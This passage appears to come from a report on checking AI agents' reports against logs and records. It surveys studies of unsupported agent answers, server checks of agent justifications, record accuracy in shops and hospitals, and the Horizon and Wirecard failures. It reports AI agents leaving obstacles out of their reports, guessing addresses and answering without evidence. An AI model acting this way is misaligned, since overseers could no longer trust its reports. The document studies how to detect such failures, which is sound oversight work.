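An agent can also have the right tool available and answer without using it. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested this with small tables in which one value was missing. Suppose the shop wants to find the only one of five couriers that meets all its conditions. Courier A meets them all, and courier B meets all except possibly Saturday delivery, for which the table has no value. If B doesn't deliver on Saturdays, A is the answer, but if it does, two couriers qualify and no single answer is correct.

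In Bronder's tasks, the model could look up the missing value with one tool call, and its instructions forbade assumptions. A program checked whether the model had enough evidence for its answer by trying every possible value for the missing one. If the correct answer changed, the model needed the lookup. This test doesn't require the correct answer, so it can flag a lucky guess as well as an error.

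Bronder ran Qwen3-32B twice on each of 256 tasks. The model gave unsupported answers in 33 of the 512 attempts, or 6%. In one, it noted that the missing value could change the result, then treated the value as a "no", although under the instructions, missing meant unknown. Of the 31 tasks with an unsupported answer, 29 had one in only one of the two attempts, so a single successful attempt at a task is weak evidence that the model will always look.

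Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 attempts and gave no unsupported answers. Every task in this comparison had a missing value, so it did not test whether the model would also call the tool when it had no need to. Bronder also ran the model with the settings recommended for Qwen, not those Google recommends for Gemma.

Bronder then returned to the 33 unsupported answers and continued each conversation in three ways. The tool's replies differed only in one character, a code whose meaning the model had already seen.

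| Tool's reply | Answers withdrawn | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| A value that contradicts the answer | 33 | 0 |
| A value that supports the answer | 0 | 33 |
| No value | 0 | 33 |

The model always responded correctly when given the missing value, and an extra turn without new information changed nothing. With 33 cases, the true rate of withdrawal after contrary evidence could be as low as about 91%. The uninformative reply was an empty tool result, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user objected or asked the model to think again.

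In a separate experiment with 64 tasks, Bronder's program looked up the missing value whenever it detected an unsupported answer. It detected 21 such answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The lookups took 21 extra tool calls. They corrected all 10 errors and left the 11 lucky answers unchanged, raising the number of correct answers from 54 to 64.

The program's task was easy because each table marked its gap and the possible values were known. An agent investigating a real refund may not know which missing fact matters. Bronder also gave the model 32 tasks with complete information. All the answers stayed correct, but the program made an unnecessary lookup in 30 of the tasks by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rule would trigger needless lookups in ordinary work.

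When the gap is this easy to find, software could fetch the value before the model answers. The model had already looked it up in 41 of the 64 tasks, so this would have added 23 calls, only two more than Bronder's rule.

### Turning reasons into claims that a server can check

A log reveals a false report only after the agent has acted. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a check that runs before the action. The agent has to fill in a form instead of writing a free-text justification. The form covers the tool, the purpose, the records affected, limits such as an amount, the policy that permits the action and any outside documents that influenced it. The server compares the entries with its own facts and with the request the agent is about to send.

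For an amount, the rule is

amount in the request ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user authorised

Suppose a clerk authorises a refund of up to €120.

| Amount in the request | Amount the agent claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €105 | Up to €120 | Passes |
| €120 | Up to €105 | Refused: the request exceeds the claim |
| €150 | Up to €150 | Refused: the claim exceeds the authorisation |

The refund on the second line is within the clerk's limit, so an ordinary permission check would allow it. The mismatch suggests the agent has confused two amounts. A contradiction with a critical fact leads to refusal, and missing or uncertain information leads to human review. A correct form never gives the agent new permissions.

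Zhu and Wang compared weaker and stronger versions of the check on 48 requests that contained serious contradictions. The software only created drafts, so none of the requests took effect.

| What the server requires | Contradictory requests that became drafts |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 48 of 48 |
| A correctly completed form | 44 of 48 |
| A form that also matches the request | 28 of 48 |
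| A form that also matches the server's other facts | 0 of 48 |

Zhu and Wang wrote both the contradictions and the rules for detecting them, so the last line mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. The other lines show that a plausible justification proves little by itself.

In July 2026 the researchers asked four models to complete the forms for 12 invented tasks, and counted how often the server's verdict matched the one the researchers had specified. They later ran the current version of the checker on the saved forms, without asking the models again.

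| Attempt | Original agreement | Agreement on recheck |
|---|---|---|
| First form | 71 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| After feedback from the checker | 66 of 96 | 65 of 96 |
| Repair of a deliberately faulty form | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |

On the first attempt, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B matched the expected verdict every time. Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model that often failed to produce a readable form, accounted for 17 of the 25 failures. The other eight were calls to DeepSeek V4 Flash that returned no response. Feedback slightly reduced agreement, turning eight agreements into disagreements and three disagreements into agreements. The server allowed none of the 64 attempts it should have refused.

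These counts are weak evidence of whether an agent's stated reasons are true. The prompts included the server's facts and an instruction to describe the action truthfully, so the models mainly had to copy information into the right fields. The check may also add little where strict controls already exist. In 12 simulated attacks on banking tasks, the existing rules for high-risk actions sent every request for human review. The full check changed these verdicts to refusals but didn't stop any request that would otherwise have gone ahead.

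### A true report of the wrong action

An agent's report can match the log even when the agent has done the wrong thing. In a few of Baek and colleagues' runs, agents guessed an employee's email address instead of looking it up, and six messages went to the same wrong domain. A report that listed the guessed address would agree with the log, and only a check against the staff directory would reveal the mistake.

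Gurram measured how often one wrong input leads to a wrong answer. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the software changed one detail before running it, such as replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error message, 71% of answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call correctly. Nothing in the altered call was invalid, so a checker would have to compare it with the user's original request to find the error.

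Deciding which call a request requires is error-prone. The answer key for Gurram's tasks listed the expected calls, but it contradicted the agent's instructions in 360 of the 945 tasks that could be checked, so Gurram had to rebuild it from the requests.

### Effects beyond the log

A log entry for a payment records what the agent requested and what the payment service returned. It won't show that the bank rejected the transfer the next day, even if the log is tamper-evident.

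Some effects may not appear in the log. In Vispute and Kadam's design, the command log would show that the agent had started a program, but not necessarily what that program sent over the internet. The file watcher covers only the agent's working folders. Zhu and Wang likewise exclude any effect that bypasses their server. The shop can check the log against the bank statement for payments and the courier's records for deliveries.

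### Checking from the log to the report

A checker that starts with the agent's claims can't find what the agent left out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

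To find the rest, a checker has to start from the log and look for each important event in the report. Vispute and Kadam's reconciler does this for the agent's step-by-step record, but the agent could list a failed step there and still leave it out of the summary that the clerk reads, so the shop has to check the summary too. If the summary had to mention every call, the clerk would be reading the whole log, so the shop needs rules about which entries matter.

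| Log entry | Must the summary mention it? |
|---|---|
| 30 successful searches | No |
| A lookup that failed once and then worked | No |
| A returns policy that the agent couldn't open | Yes |
| A refund of €120 | Yes |
| A change to the customer's address | Yes |

The shop could start by requiring the agent to report every action that changes something and every failure it didn't later overcome. A program can apply both rules to the log without knowing what the agent was thinking. It still has to recognise whether the summary mentions each event, and a vague phrase such as "after some checks" shouldn't count.

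If an agent never tries to open the returns policy, the log contains no failed attempt, and the agent's summary may match the log in both directions. For predictable tasks, the shop can list the steps that the log must contain, much as Finbot lists the fields that an answer must include. If the log contains a refund but no earlier successful reading of the returns policy, the program can send the case to a clerk.

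## Field studies of how accurate trusted records are

Most of the experiments on summaries, payments and agents treated the record as correct. Researchers have also checked working organisations' records against what was on the shelves, filmed conversations and patients' own accounts. They found error rates from almost zero to about two-thirds, depending on the kind of record.

### Stock records and shelves

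Stock records are easy to test because anyone can count what is on the shelf. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one US retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, so the retailer couldn't have solved the problem by fixing a few badly run stores.

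*Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same rate in 11 supermarkets of a British chain. An outside firm counted the stock, and the researchers compared the counts with 139,828 records.

| Stock record | Share of records | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the count | 35.3% | None |
| Too high | 39.4% | 5.9 units |
| Too low | 25.3% | 6.6 units |

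Ignoring differences of a single unit would raise the share of matching records only to about half. However, errors in the two directions largely cancel out. The average record was 0.66 units too high and the average stock was 13 units, so a store's total would be only about 5% too high even though two-thirds of its records were wrong.

Stock records become inaccurate because of theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and mistakes at the till, and these stores went between 91 and 244 days without a full count. Correcting the records can also introduce errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study by Rinehart, who traced around 80% of discrepancies to the procedures for correcting discrepancies. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a program overwrite records automatically.

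When a stock record is too high, the ordering system may not reorder a product that has run out. Rekik and colleagues had one store count all its stock and compared its sales with those of a similar store. Sales rose by about 11% over the next two months, and the whole increase came from products whose records had been too high. The 11% is a rough estimate because each group had only one store, but the pattern across products is consistent with missed reorders.

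A model that answers customers from such a record can therefore offer boots that the shop doesn't have, and a check against the same record won't catch the mistake.

Some records are far more accurate. For *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events* (2019), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues used the prescription claims that pharmacies in Quebec send to the public insurer. In an earlier validation study, they had found that these claims gave the right drug 100% of the time and the right date 98.5% of the time. The insurer uses the claims to decide what it covers, so pharmacies probably have a strong reason to enter them correctly.

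### Medical notes and what people said

Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes that junior doctors wrote. Senior clinicians classed 1,230 points as major, meaning that leaving them out could seriously affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly, contradicted 4.1% and omitted 28.3%. In one case, a doctor said a stomach tube had drained 100 ml, but the note gave 600 ml. In another, a patient said she still felt nauseous, but the note read "denies nausea or vomiting".

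Of the 882 major points in the notes, 50 (5.7%) were wrong. Individual junior doctors recorded between 35.5% and 88.9% of major points correctly, and more experience made no detectable difference. Everyone knew about the camera, so ordinary notes may be worse.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares the notes from 49 visits at clinics for US veterans with video recordings of those visits. Nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers couldn't verify from the recording. Some of it may have been true, since a doctor can know something from an earlier visit or notice it without saying so.

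*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients of three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21.1% believed they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The share who believed they had found a mistake was 10% among patients who had read one note and 27% among those who had read four or more. These are shares of patients, not of notes. Only 22% of the invited patients replied, and nobody checked their reports against other evidence.

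One patient in the survey compared a summary of her pathology report with the detailed report. The summary listed two lymph nodes with cancer, but the detailed report listed three. Her doctor had read only the summary, and by her account the third node changed the treatment. Other patients found someone else's information in their notes, which accounted for 6.5% of the very serious mistakes that Bell and colleagues could classify. With an error of this kind, a checker that looked up the right patient would still retrieve the other person's information.

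### Which side was right

These studies all count differences between two accounts, but they don't all establish which account was wrong.

| Comparison | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stock record and physical count | The record was wrong, if the count was right | When and how the error arose |
| Note and film | The note doesn't match what people said | Whether what they said was true |
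| Note and patient's memory | The patient disagrees with the note | Who is right |
| Note and hospital table | The two don't match | Which is right, or whether both are wrong |

Kwon and colleagues found that 27% of items were inconsistent between hospital notes and tables, and these items belong in the last row. Checking whether the note or the table was right would require a third source, such as a repeat blood test, which few field studies have.

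Volunteers may also differ from people who don't take part. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, researchers observed 12 emergency physicians without fully explaining why. When the researchers revealed the deception, three withdrew, citing privacy. If less careful doctors are more likely to withdraw, the measured error rate will be too low.

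### Copied text

Errors spread when staff copy old notes into new ones. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and 46% of that came from notes by a different author.

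The duplicated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Part of that increase probably comes from the method. The data begin in January 2015, so a program looking for the source of a 2015 note had few earlier notes to search.

Steinkamp and colleagues measured copying but not errors, and much of the copied text was presumably correct. They argue that doctors have good reason to copy, because the software requires a new note for every visit and old information would otherwise be hard to find. But a copied error is hard to remove, and its copies look like separate confirmations to a checker such as VeriFact.

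### Notes that AI drafts

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 such products are in use in England, none of them regulated as a medical device.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in California in 2024. The 31 participating doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes on their own patients. They found that 18% of the drafts had omissions, 11.5% contained invented information, and 5.3% had errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

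Those errors were in drafts, and doctors may have corrected them before filing. Among 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. That doesn't prove the doctors were careless, because about two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns. Researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings to find out how many errors reach the record.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 44% of the 141 current users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of it, 16% corrected a tenth or less. The survey can't show whether the second group had better drafts or read them less carefully.

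Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. An AI model proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a panel of AI models rejected any that it could reasonably defend. At least one proposed error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

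Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors upheld nearly all of them, but the error rate depends heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it accepted 79% of the proposed errors instead of 9%. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. An organisation can therefore compare two scribes only if the same reviewers apply the same rules to both.

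Other AI drafts repeat information that was once correct. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries for rehabilitation patients at a Japanese hospital. Twelve were contextual errors, typically old assessment results presented as current. A record check that ignores dates would not catch such errors.

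### When a later model reads an earlier model's note

Once a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, it becomes part of the trusted record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested what later models do with such text. The researchers had a model rewrite one passage in each of 300 hospital-stay records from MIMIC-III, which predates AI scribes. They then made a second version of each rewritten passage that also mentioned, as an unconfirmed possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere in the record. Another model summarised the stay from each version.

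When Google's Gemma 4 26B, the main model, wrote the summaries, the planted diagnosis appeared in the second summary but not the first in 24.6% of cases if it was medically related to the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it was not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 6% to 31% for related diagnoses and from 3% to 24% for unrelated ones. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard measures of summary quality didn't reveal the change.

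A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 appeared in a summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or changed the patient's care. Because the sample is small and the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows how easily such text can spread but doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

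A record check would probably miss these errors, because the planted diagnosis would appear in what looked like an ordinary clinical note. The summary isn't independent of that note, even if different companies built the two models. A hospital can reduce the problem by labelling AI-drafted passages and checking claims against data that the scribe doesn't write, such as laboratory results or dispensing records. To check claims about what a patient said, it would need to keep the recording.

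### What wrong records do to a check

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 950 are correct. A checker compares each claim with the relevant entry and never misreads it, but 6% of the entries are wrong, close to the rate among the major points in Treloar and colleagues' notes. If the model's errors are unrelated to those in the records, the checker will wrongly flag 57 of the 950 correct claims because their entries are wrong. It will also flag 47 of the 50 wrong claims because their entries are correct.

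The other three wrong claims are checked against entries that are also wrong. If the claims are yes-or-no statements, such as "the patient felt sick", each wrong claim matches its wrong entry and the check misses all three. If they are amounts, the wrong claim and the wrong entry will rarely match, so the checker will usually flag the claim.

The result changes if the model gets some of its information from the same records. In the last column below, the model copied 30 of the 60 wrong entries and made 20 errors of its own.

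| | Yes-or-no claims, unrelated errors | Amounts, unrelated errors | Model copied 30 wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 47 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong claims missed | 3 | about 0 | 30 |
| Correct claims flagged | 57 | 57 | 30 |
| Wrong claims left if a program replaces every flagged claim with the entry | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Bad records mainly cause false alarms when the errors are unrelated, but when the model copies from the records, there are fewer false alarms and many more missed errors. The number of alarms falls from 104 or 107 to 50, so a clerk who saw only that number might think the check had improved.

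The last row is always 60 because replacing every flagged claim leaves the organisation with what its records contain. Here that makes the output worse, because the model made only 50 errors. Automatic replacement helps only if the records are more accurate than the model. Otherwise, someone has to check a third source. Doing so also improves the records, because each false alarm in this example exposes a wrong entry.

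If a better model got only 1% of the yes-or-no claims wrong, the checker would flag about 9 wrong claims and 59 correct ones. With stock records like those in the British supermarkets, it would flag about 615 of the original 950 correct claims. The calculation also assumes that every claim has an entry in the records, but the ward-round notes omitted 28% of the major points.

### Medication reconciliation

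Hospital staff have long done a similar check, called medication reconciliation. When a patient enters or leaves hospital, a clinician lists the medicines the patient takes at home, compares the list with the hospital's prescriptions, and resolves the differences. According to *Design of MARQUIS2*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made this a national safety goal in 2005, but many hospitals still do it poorly. It is also slow, taking an average of 46 minutes per patient on admission to internal medicine in a study that Tamblyn and colleagues cite.

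Reconciliation reduces discrepancies. *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute or emergency medicine department improves outcomes for patients* summarises a 2013 Colombian trial in which 61% of patients had at least one discrepancy when a pharmacist took the medication history, compared with 94% when a doctor did. The reviewers judged a third of the discrepancies unlikely to cause harm.

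Tamblyn and colleagues tested whether fewer discrepancies also meant less harm. They randomly assigned four units of a Montreal hospital system to use reconciliation software or to continue as usual, and followed 3,491 patients. The software fetched each patient's list of medicines from the insurer, displayed it beside the hospital's list, and required a decision on every medicine before discharge. To measure harm, they telephoned patients about a month later, and two doctors who didn't know each patient's group judged whether a medicine had caused any new problem.

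| Patients with at least one | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy of any kind | 26.4% | 56.0% |
| Medicine left out by mistake | 7.9% | 42.9% |
| Unintended change of dose | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Injury from a medicine within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | 26.2% | 26.6% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The odds of injury were almost equal after adjustment for differences between the groups, with an odds ratio of 0.97.

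Part of the explanation may be how the trial defined a discrepancy. If a medicine on the insurer's list was missing from the discharge prescription and the patient's file didn't show that someone had stopped it, the researchers counted a discrepancy. The software displayed that list and made doctors give a reason for each change. A doctor in the usual-care group who stopped a medicine deliberately but didn't record it would have added a discrepancy without making a mistake. Tamblyn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the usual-care figure.

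Many real discrepancies also do no harm, for example because the patient notices that a medicine is missing or a local pharmacist rings the doctor. Estimates of the share that could cause significant harm range from 28% to 91%, so researchers evidently don't agree on what counts. If discrepancies injured one in fifty of the patients who had them, reducing the share of patients with a discrepancy by 30 percentage points would prevent injuries to 0.6% of all patients, but the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 2.5 points or more.

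Because the trial had only four units, its results are compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of injury to an increase of about half. They therefore don't prove that reconciliation has no effect on harm.

Medicines can also injure patients even when every medication list agrees. In the trial, each new medicine raised the odds of injury by 9%, and each change to a patient's existing medicines raised them by 5%. Reconciliation confirms that the doctor intended a new medicine, but not that the patient will tolerate it or take it correctly. About 44% of patients didn't follow at least one of the changes. Tamblyn and colleagues note that the only earlier programmes to reduce injuries also had a pharmacist review the medicines and follow up with patients after discharge.

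A shop that checks its refund messages could get a similar result. Discrepancies might fall by half while complaints stayed the same, if most discrepancies were one-day date differences and most complaints were about refunds the bank had rejected. To find out whether the check helps customers, the shop would also have to count late and wrong refunds.

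## Cases in which reconciliation failed

A supermarket with wrong stock records loses some sales. The harm is much greater when an organisation uses wrong records to prosecute people, or to assure investors and savers that their money exists. Courts and regulators have examined several such failures in enough detail to show who compared what and how they responded to the discrepancies.

### Horizon and the missing cash

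Subpostmasters run most British post offices as self-employed agents of the Post Office. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and cash delivery, and calculated how much money the branch should have. At the end of every accounting period, subpostmasters counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally treated the difference as their debt.

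A shortfall could appear without any cash going missing. The High Court's December 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office* describes a fault at Dalmellington in Scotland. In October 2015 the subpostmaster there recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash at a part-time branch. The screen didn't move on, so the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 delivered, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

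The cash count and the computer total differed by £24,000, but the difference alone didn't show which was wrong. A third record could settle it, because the branch that sent the cash had recorded only £8,000 going out.

According to the High Court's earlier judgment in the same case, from March 2019, subpostmasters could once put a disputed difference in a suspense account. The Post Office removed that option in 2005. After that, subpostmasters had to pay the difference or agree to settle it later before they could start the next period's accounts. Some paid from their savings, while others signed accounts they knew didn't match their cash, which exposed them to charges of false accounting.

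The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also decided how hard to look for faults in Horizon. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

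Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. The inquiry also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that the Horizon system was faulty.

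Two of the four conditions for a useful check failed here. The record was wrong, and the people who acted on the discrepancies had decided in advance which side to believe. The reconciliation worked in that it revealed a real difference between Horizon and the cash in the till. A shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if a clerk rejected a customer's complaint about a missing refund because the ledger showed a payment.

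### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone shows otherwise. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its documents as evidence.

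That proof could be weak. In a comment below Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a computer expert with long experience as a witness recalls that a Marks & Spencer store detective once vouched for a computer. The expert therefore opposes simply bringing back the old rule.

It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, states that the Post Office relied on it in the prosecutions. The journalist behind Post Office Scandal writes that they know of no case involving a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. Both accounts could be right, because a presumption can affect a trial without being mentioned if nobody challenges the computer and the court therefore has no reason to ask whether it works.

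Abolishing the legal presumption that computers work correctly would do little for defendants who don't know what to challenge. An opinion article in Computer Weekly argues that people without access to Horizon had to explain how it was unreliable, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar responsibility to reveal its weaknesses. The claim about the Post Office is too strong for criminal cases, since prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence. But that duty is of limited use if the prosecutor doesn't look for faults, or if the defence can't afford an expert to say which logs to request.

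The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. The call closed that April, and nearly a year later members of the House of Lords were still asking what would follow. Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed an amendment, whose text appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have removed the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence in three situations:

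- nobody challenges the evidence
- the court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable

She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to deal with the issue through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also described a letter from her about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects a system to pass formal tests before a court relies on its output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped functioning.

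The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, is more worried about the effects of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* refer to "potentially severe consequences". This is a good argument against a blanket requirement, because phones and computers now supply evidence in a great many trials, but a weaker one against Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have required no such proof for evidence that nobody challenged.

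At the same meeting, the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the Lords who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to make parties comply with existing law on hearsay, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When computer output depends on information from a person, that section requires proof that the information was accurate. This could help in a case like the shop's mistyped returns form, but it wouldn't reveal a fault like Dalmellington's, where the person entered the right amount and the software repeated it.

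*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* leave the hearsay rules unchanged and don't mention the presumption. The committee signed them in June, and most took effect on 5 October. The Post Office is still contesting older cases. Parallel Parliament records Lord Beamish saying in the March debate that it was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon. The subpostmaster in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome.

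In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it. She also warned that a presumption of reliability is harder to defend now that AI systems routinely produce false information. The risk is greatest where an AI model writes entries in an organisation's records. A court that sees only those records might presume that an entry the model made up came from a computer that was working properly.

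### Wirecard and the letters from the bank

The Post Office had a genuine cash count and a faulty computer record. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the books agreed with outside evidence that was false.

Wirecard reported large profits from payments that partner firms processed on its behalf, mainly in Asia. Some of the proceeds supposedly sat in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. By 2020, Wirecard's books showed €1.9 billion in these accounts, about a quarter of its total assets.

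The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard's books. Auditors check that a company's cash exists by comparing the company's figure with the bank's. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for several years EY had not obtained the bank's figure directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. These documents matched the books, and EY approved the accounts.

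After the Financial Times published allegations of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it didn't have enough evidence to confirm that the partner business's revenues were real. By then, Wirecard was saying that the money was at two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the account documents were forged. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the balances probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

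In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

Reconciliation failed because the evidence was not independent of the company. ISA 505, the international auditing standard on external confirmations, defines a confirmation as a reply that the auditor receives directly from the outside party, and it requires the auditor to keep control of the requests. The reason follows from the Bayes calculation for the shop's ledger. A company that has invented a balance of €1.9 billion will make sure any letter it hands over shows €1.9 billion, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the agreement.

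| How the auditor gets the confirmation | What a dishonest company needs to do |
|---|---|
| The company hands over a letter from the bank | Forge a letter |
| A trustee whom the company chose sends it | Recruit or deceive the trustee |
| The auditor writes to an address from the company | Control the address |
| The auditor finds the bank's address independently and the bank replies directly | Corrupt someone at the bank |

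Each method in the table makes the deception harder than the one above it, though even the last isn't perfect. The same ordering applies to AI agents, whether or not the agent is dishonest. If an agent reports that it sent a refund and attaches a confirmation, the model may have generated the attachment itself. A program that checks the refund's status with the payment service over its own connection gets an answer that the agent could not have written.

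### The leak at Thorp

Thorp, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. Its operators kept material accounts, comparing what should be in the plant with what they measured. In one check, they compared the amount of nuclear material that the incoming fuel should contain with the amount they measured in the tanks of dissolved fuel.

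In 2004 a pipe leading to one of those tanks began to fail. The tank hung from rods and moved while its contents were being stirred, which gradually weakened the pipe. Liquid leaked into the sealed concrete cell around it. By 20 April 2005, when a camera showed the broken pipe, about 83,000 litres had escaped, containing some 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The amount of plutonium was 20 times the loss that international inspectors aim to detect. The liquid stayed inside the cell, which was lined with steel to contain leaks, and nobody was hurt.

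In 2007, an investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the British nuclear safety regulator, found that the operators had missed several opportunities to discover the leak earlier. Samples from the bottom of the cell had contained uranium months before. The cell also had equipment to measure the level of any liquid that collected there, but staff had become used to ignoring alarms and working with safety equipment in poor condition. Even when the accounts showed that something was wrong, staff didn't seem to consider a leak a credible explanation until the evidence was overwhelming.

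Samples from the cell itself showed uranium on its floor, which a calculation error in the accounts could not explain. It was reasonable to look first for innocent causes, such as measurement error or a mistake in the paperwork, but anyone who had looked at the samples and the accounts together would have had much less reason to blame the arithmetic. The operator's staff had the evidence for a diagnosis but no effective way to combine it.

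At Thorp, the last of the four conditions, that someone must act, was not met. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching the conditions of its licence, and in October 2006 a court fined it £500,000. Reconciliation did partly succeed, because the missing material became too large to dismiss and the accounts helped to prompt the camera inspection that found the pipe. However, the accounts were designed to keep track of nuclear material, and a check that runs after a batch of fuel has gone through the plant detects a leak slowly.

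An organisation can reduce this delay by giving each kind of alarm an owner and a deadline. It can also record each explanation the owner accepts. If a clerk has attributed 30 mismatches in a row to "timing", somebody can then check whether the entries arrived the next day.

### Synapse and the missing owners

Synapse was an American company that connected financial apps with banks. The banks often held the money of an app's customers in large pooled accounts, though the customers might think they each had their own bank account. Synapse kept the ledger showing how much of each pool belonged to whom.

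Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, Evolve Bank & Trust, one of its partner banks, froze payments after losing access to Synapse's systems, and more than 100,000 people couldn't reach their savings. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as trustee. In June she reported that customers had claims to about $265 million, while the banks held about $180 million. Later estimates of the shortfall ranged from $65 million to $96 million.

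Even the money that the banks did have was hard to return. Suppose a pool contains $900, and the ledger lists $500 for Ana, $300 for Ben and $200 for Carla. Comparing the totals reveals a $100 gap, but it doesn't show whether money is missing or somebody's entry is too high, or who should bear the loss. If the bank pays Ana in full and her entry later proves wrong, there won't be enough for the others. Synapse had also moved customers' money between banks, so the banks disagreed about which held whose funds.

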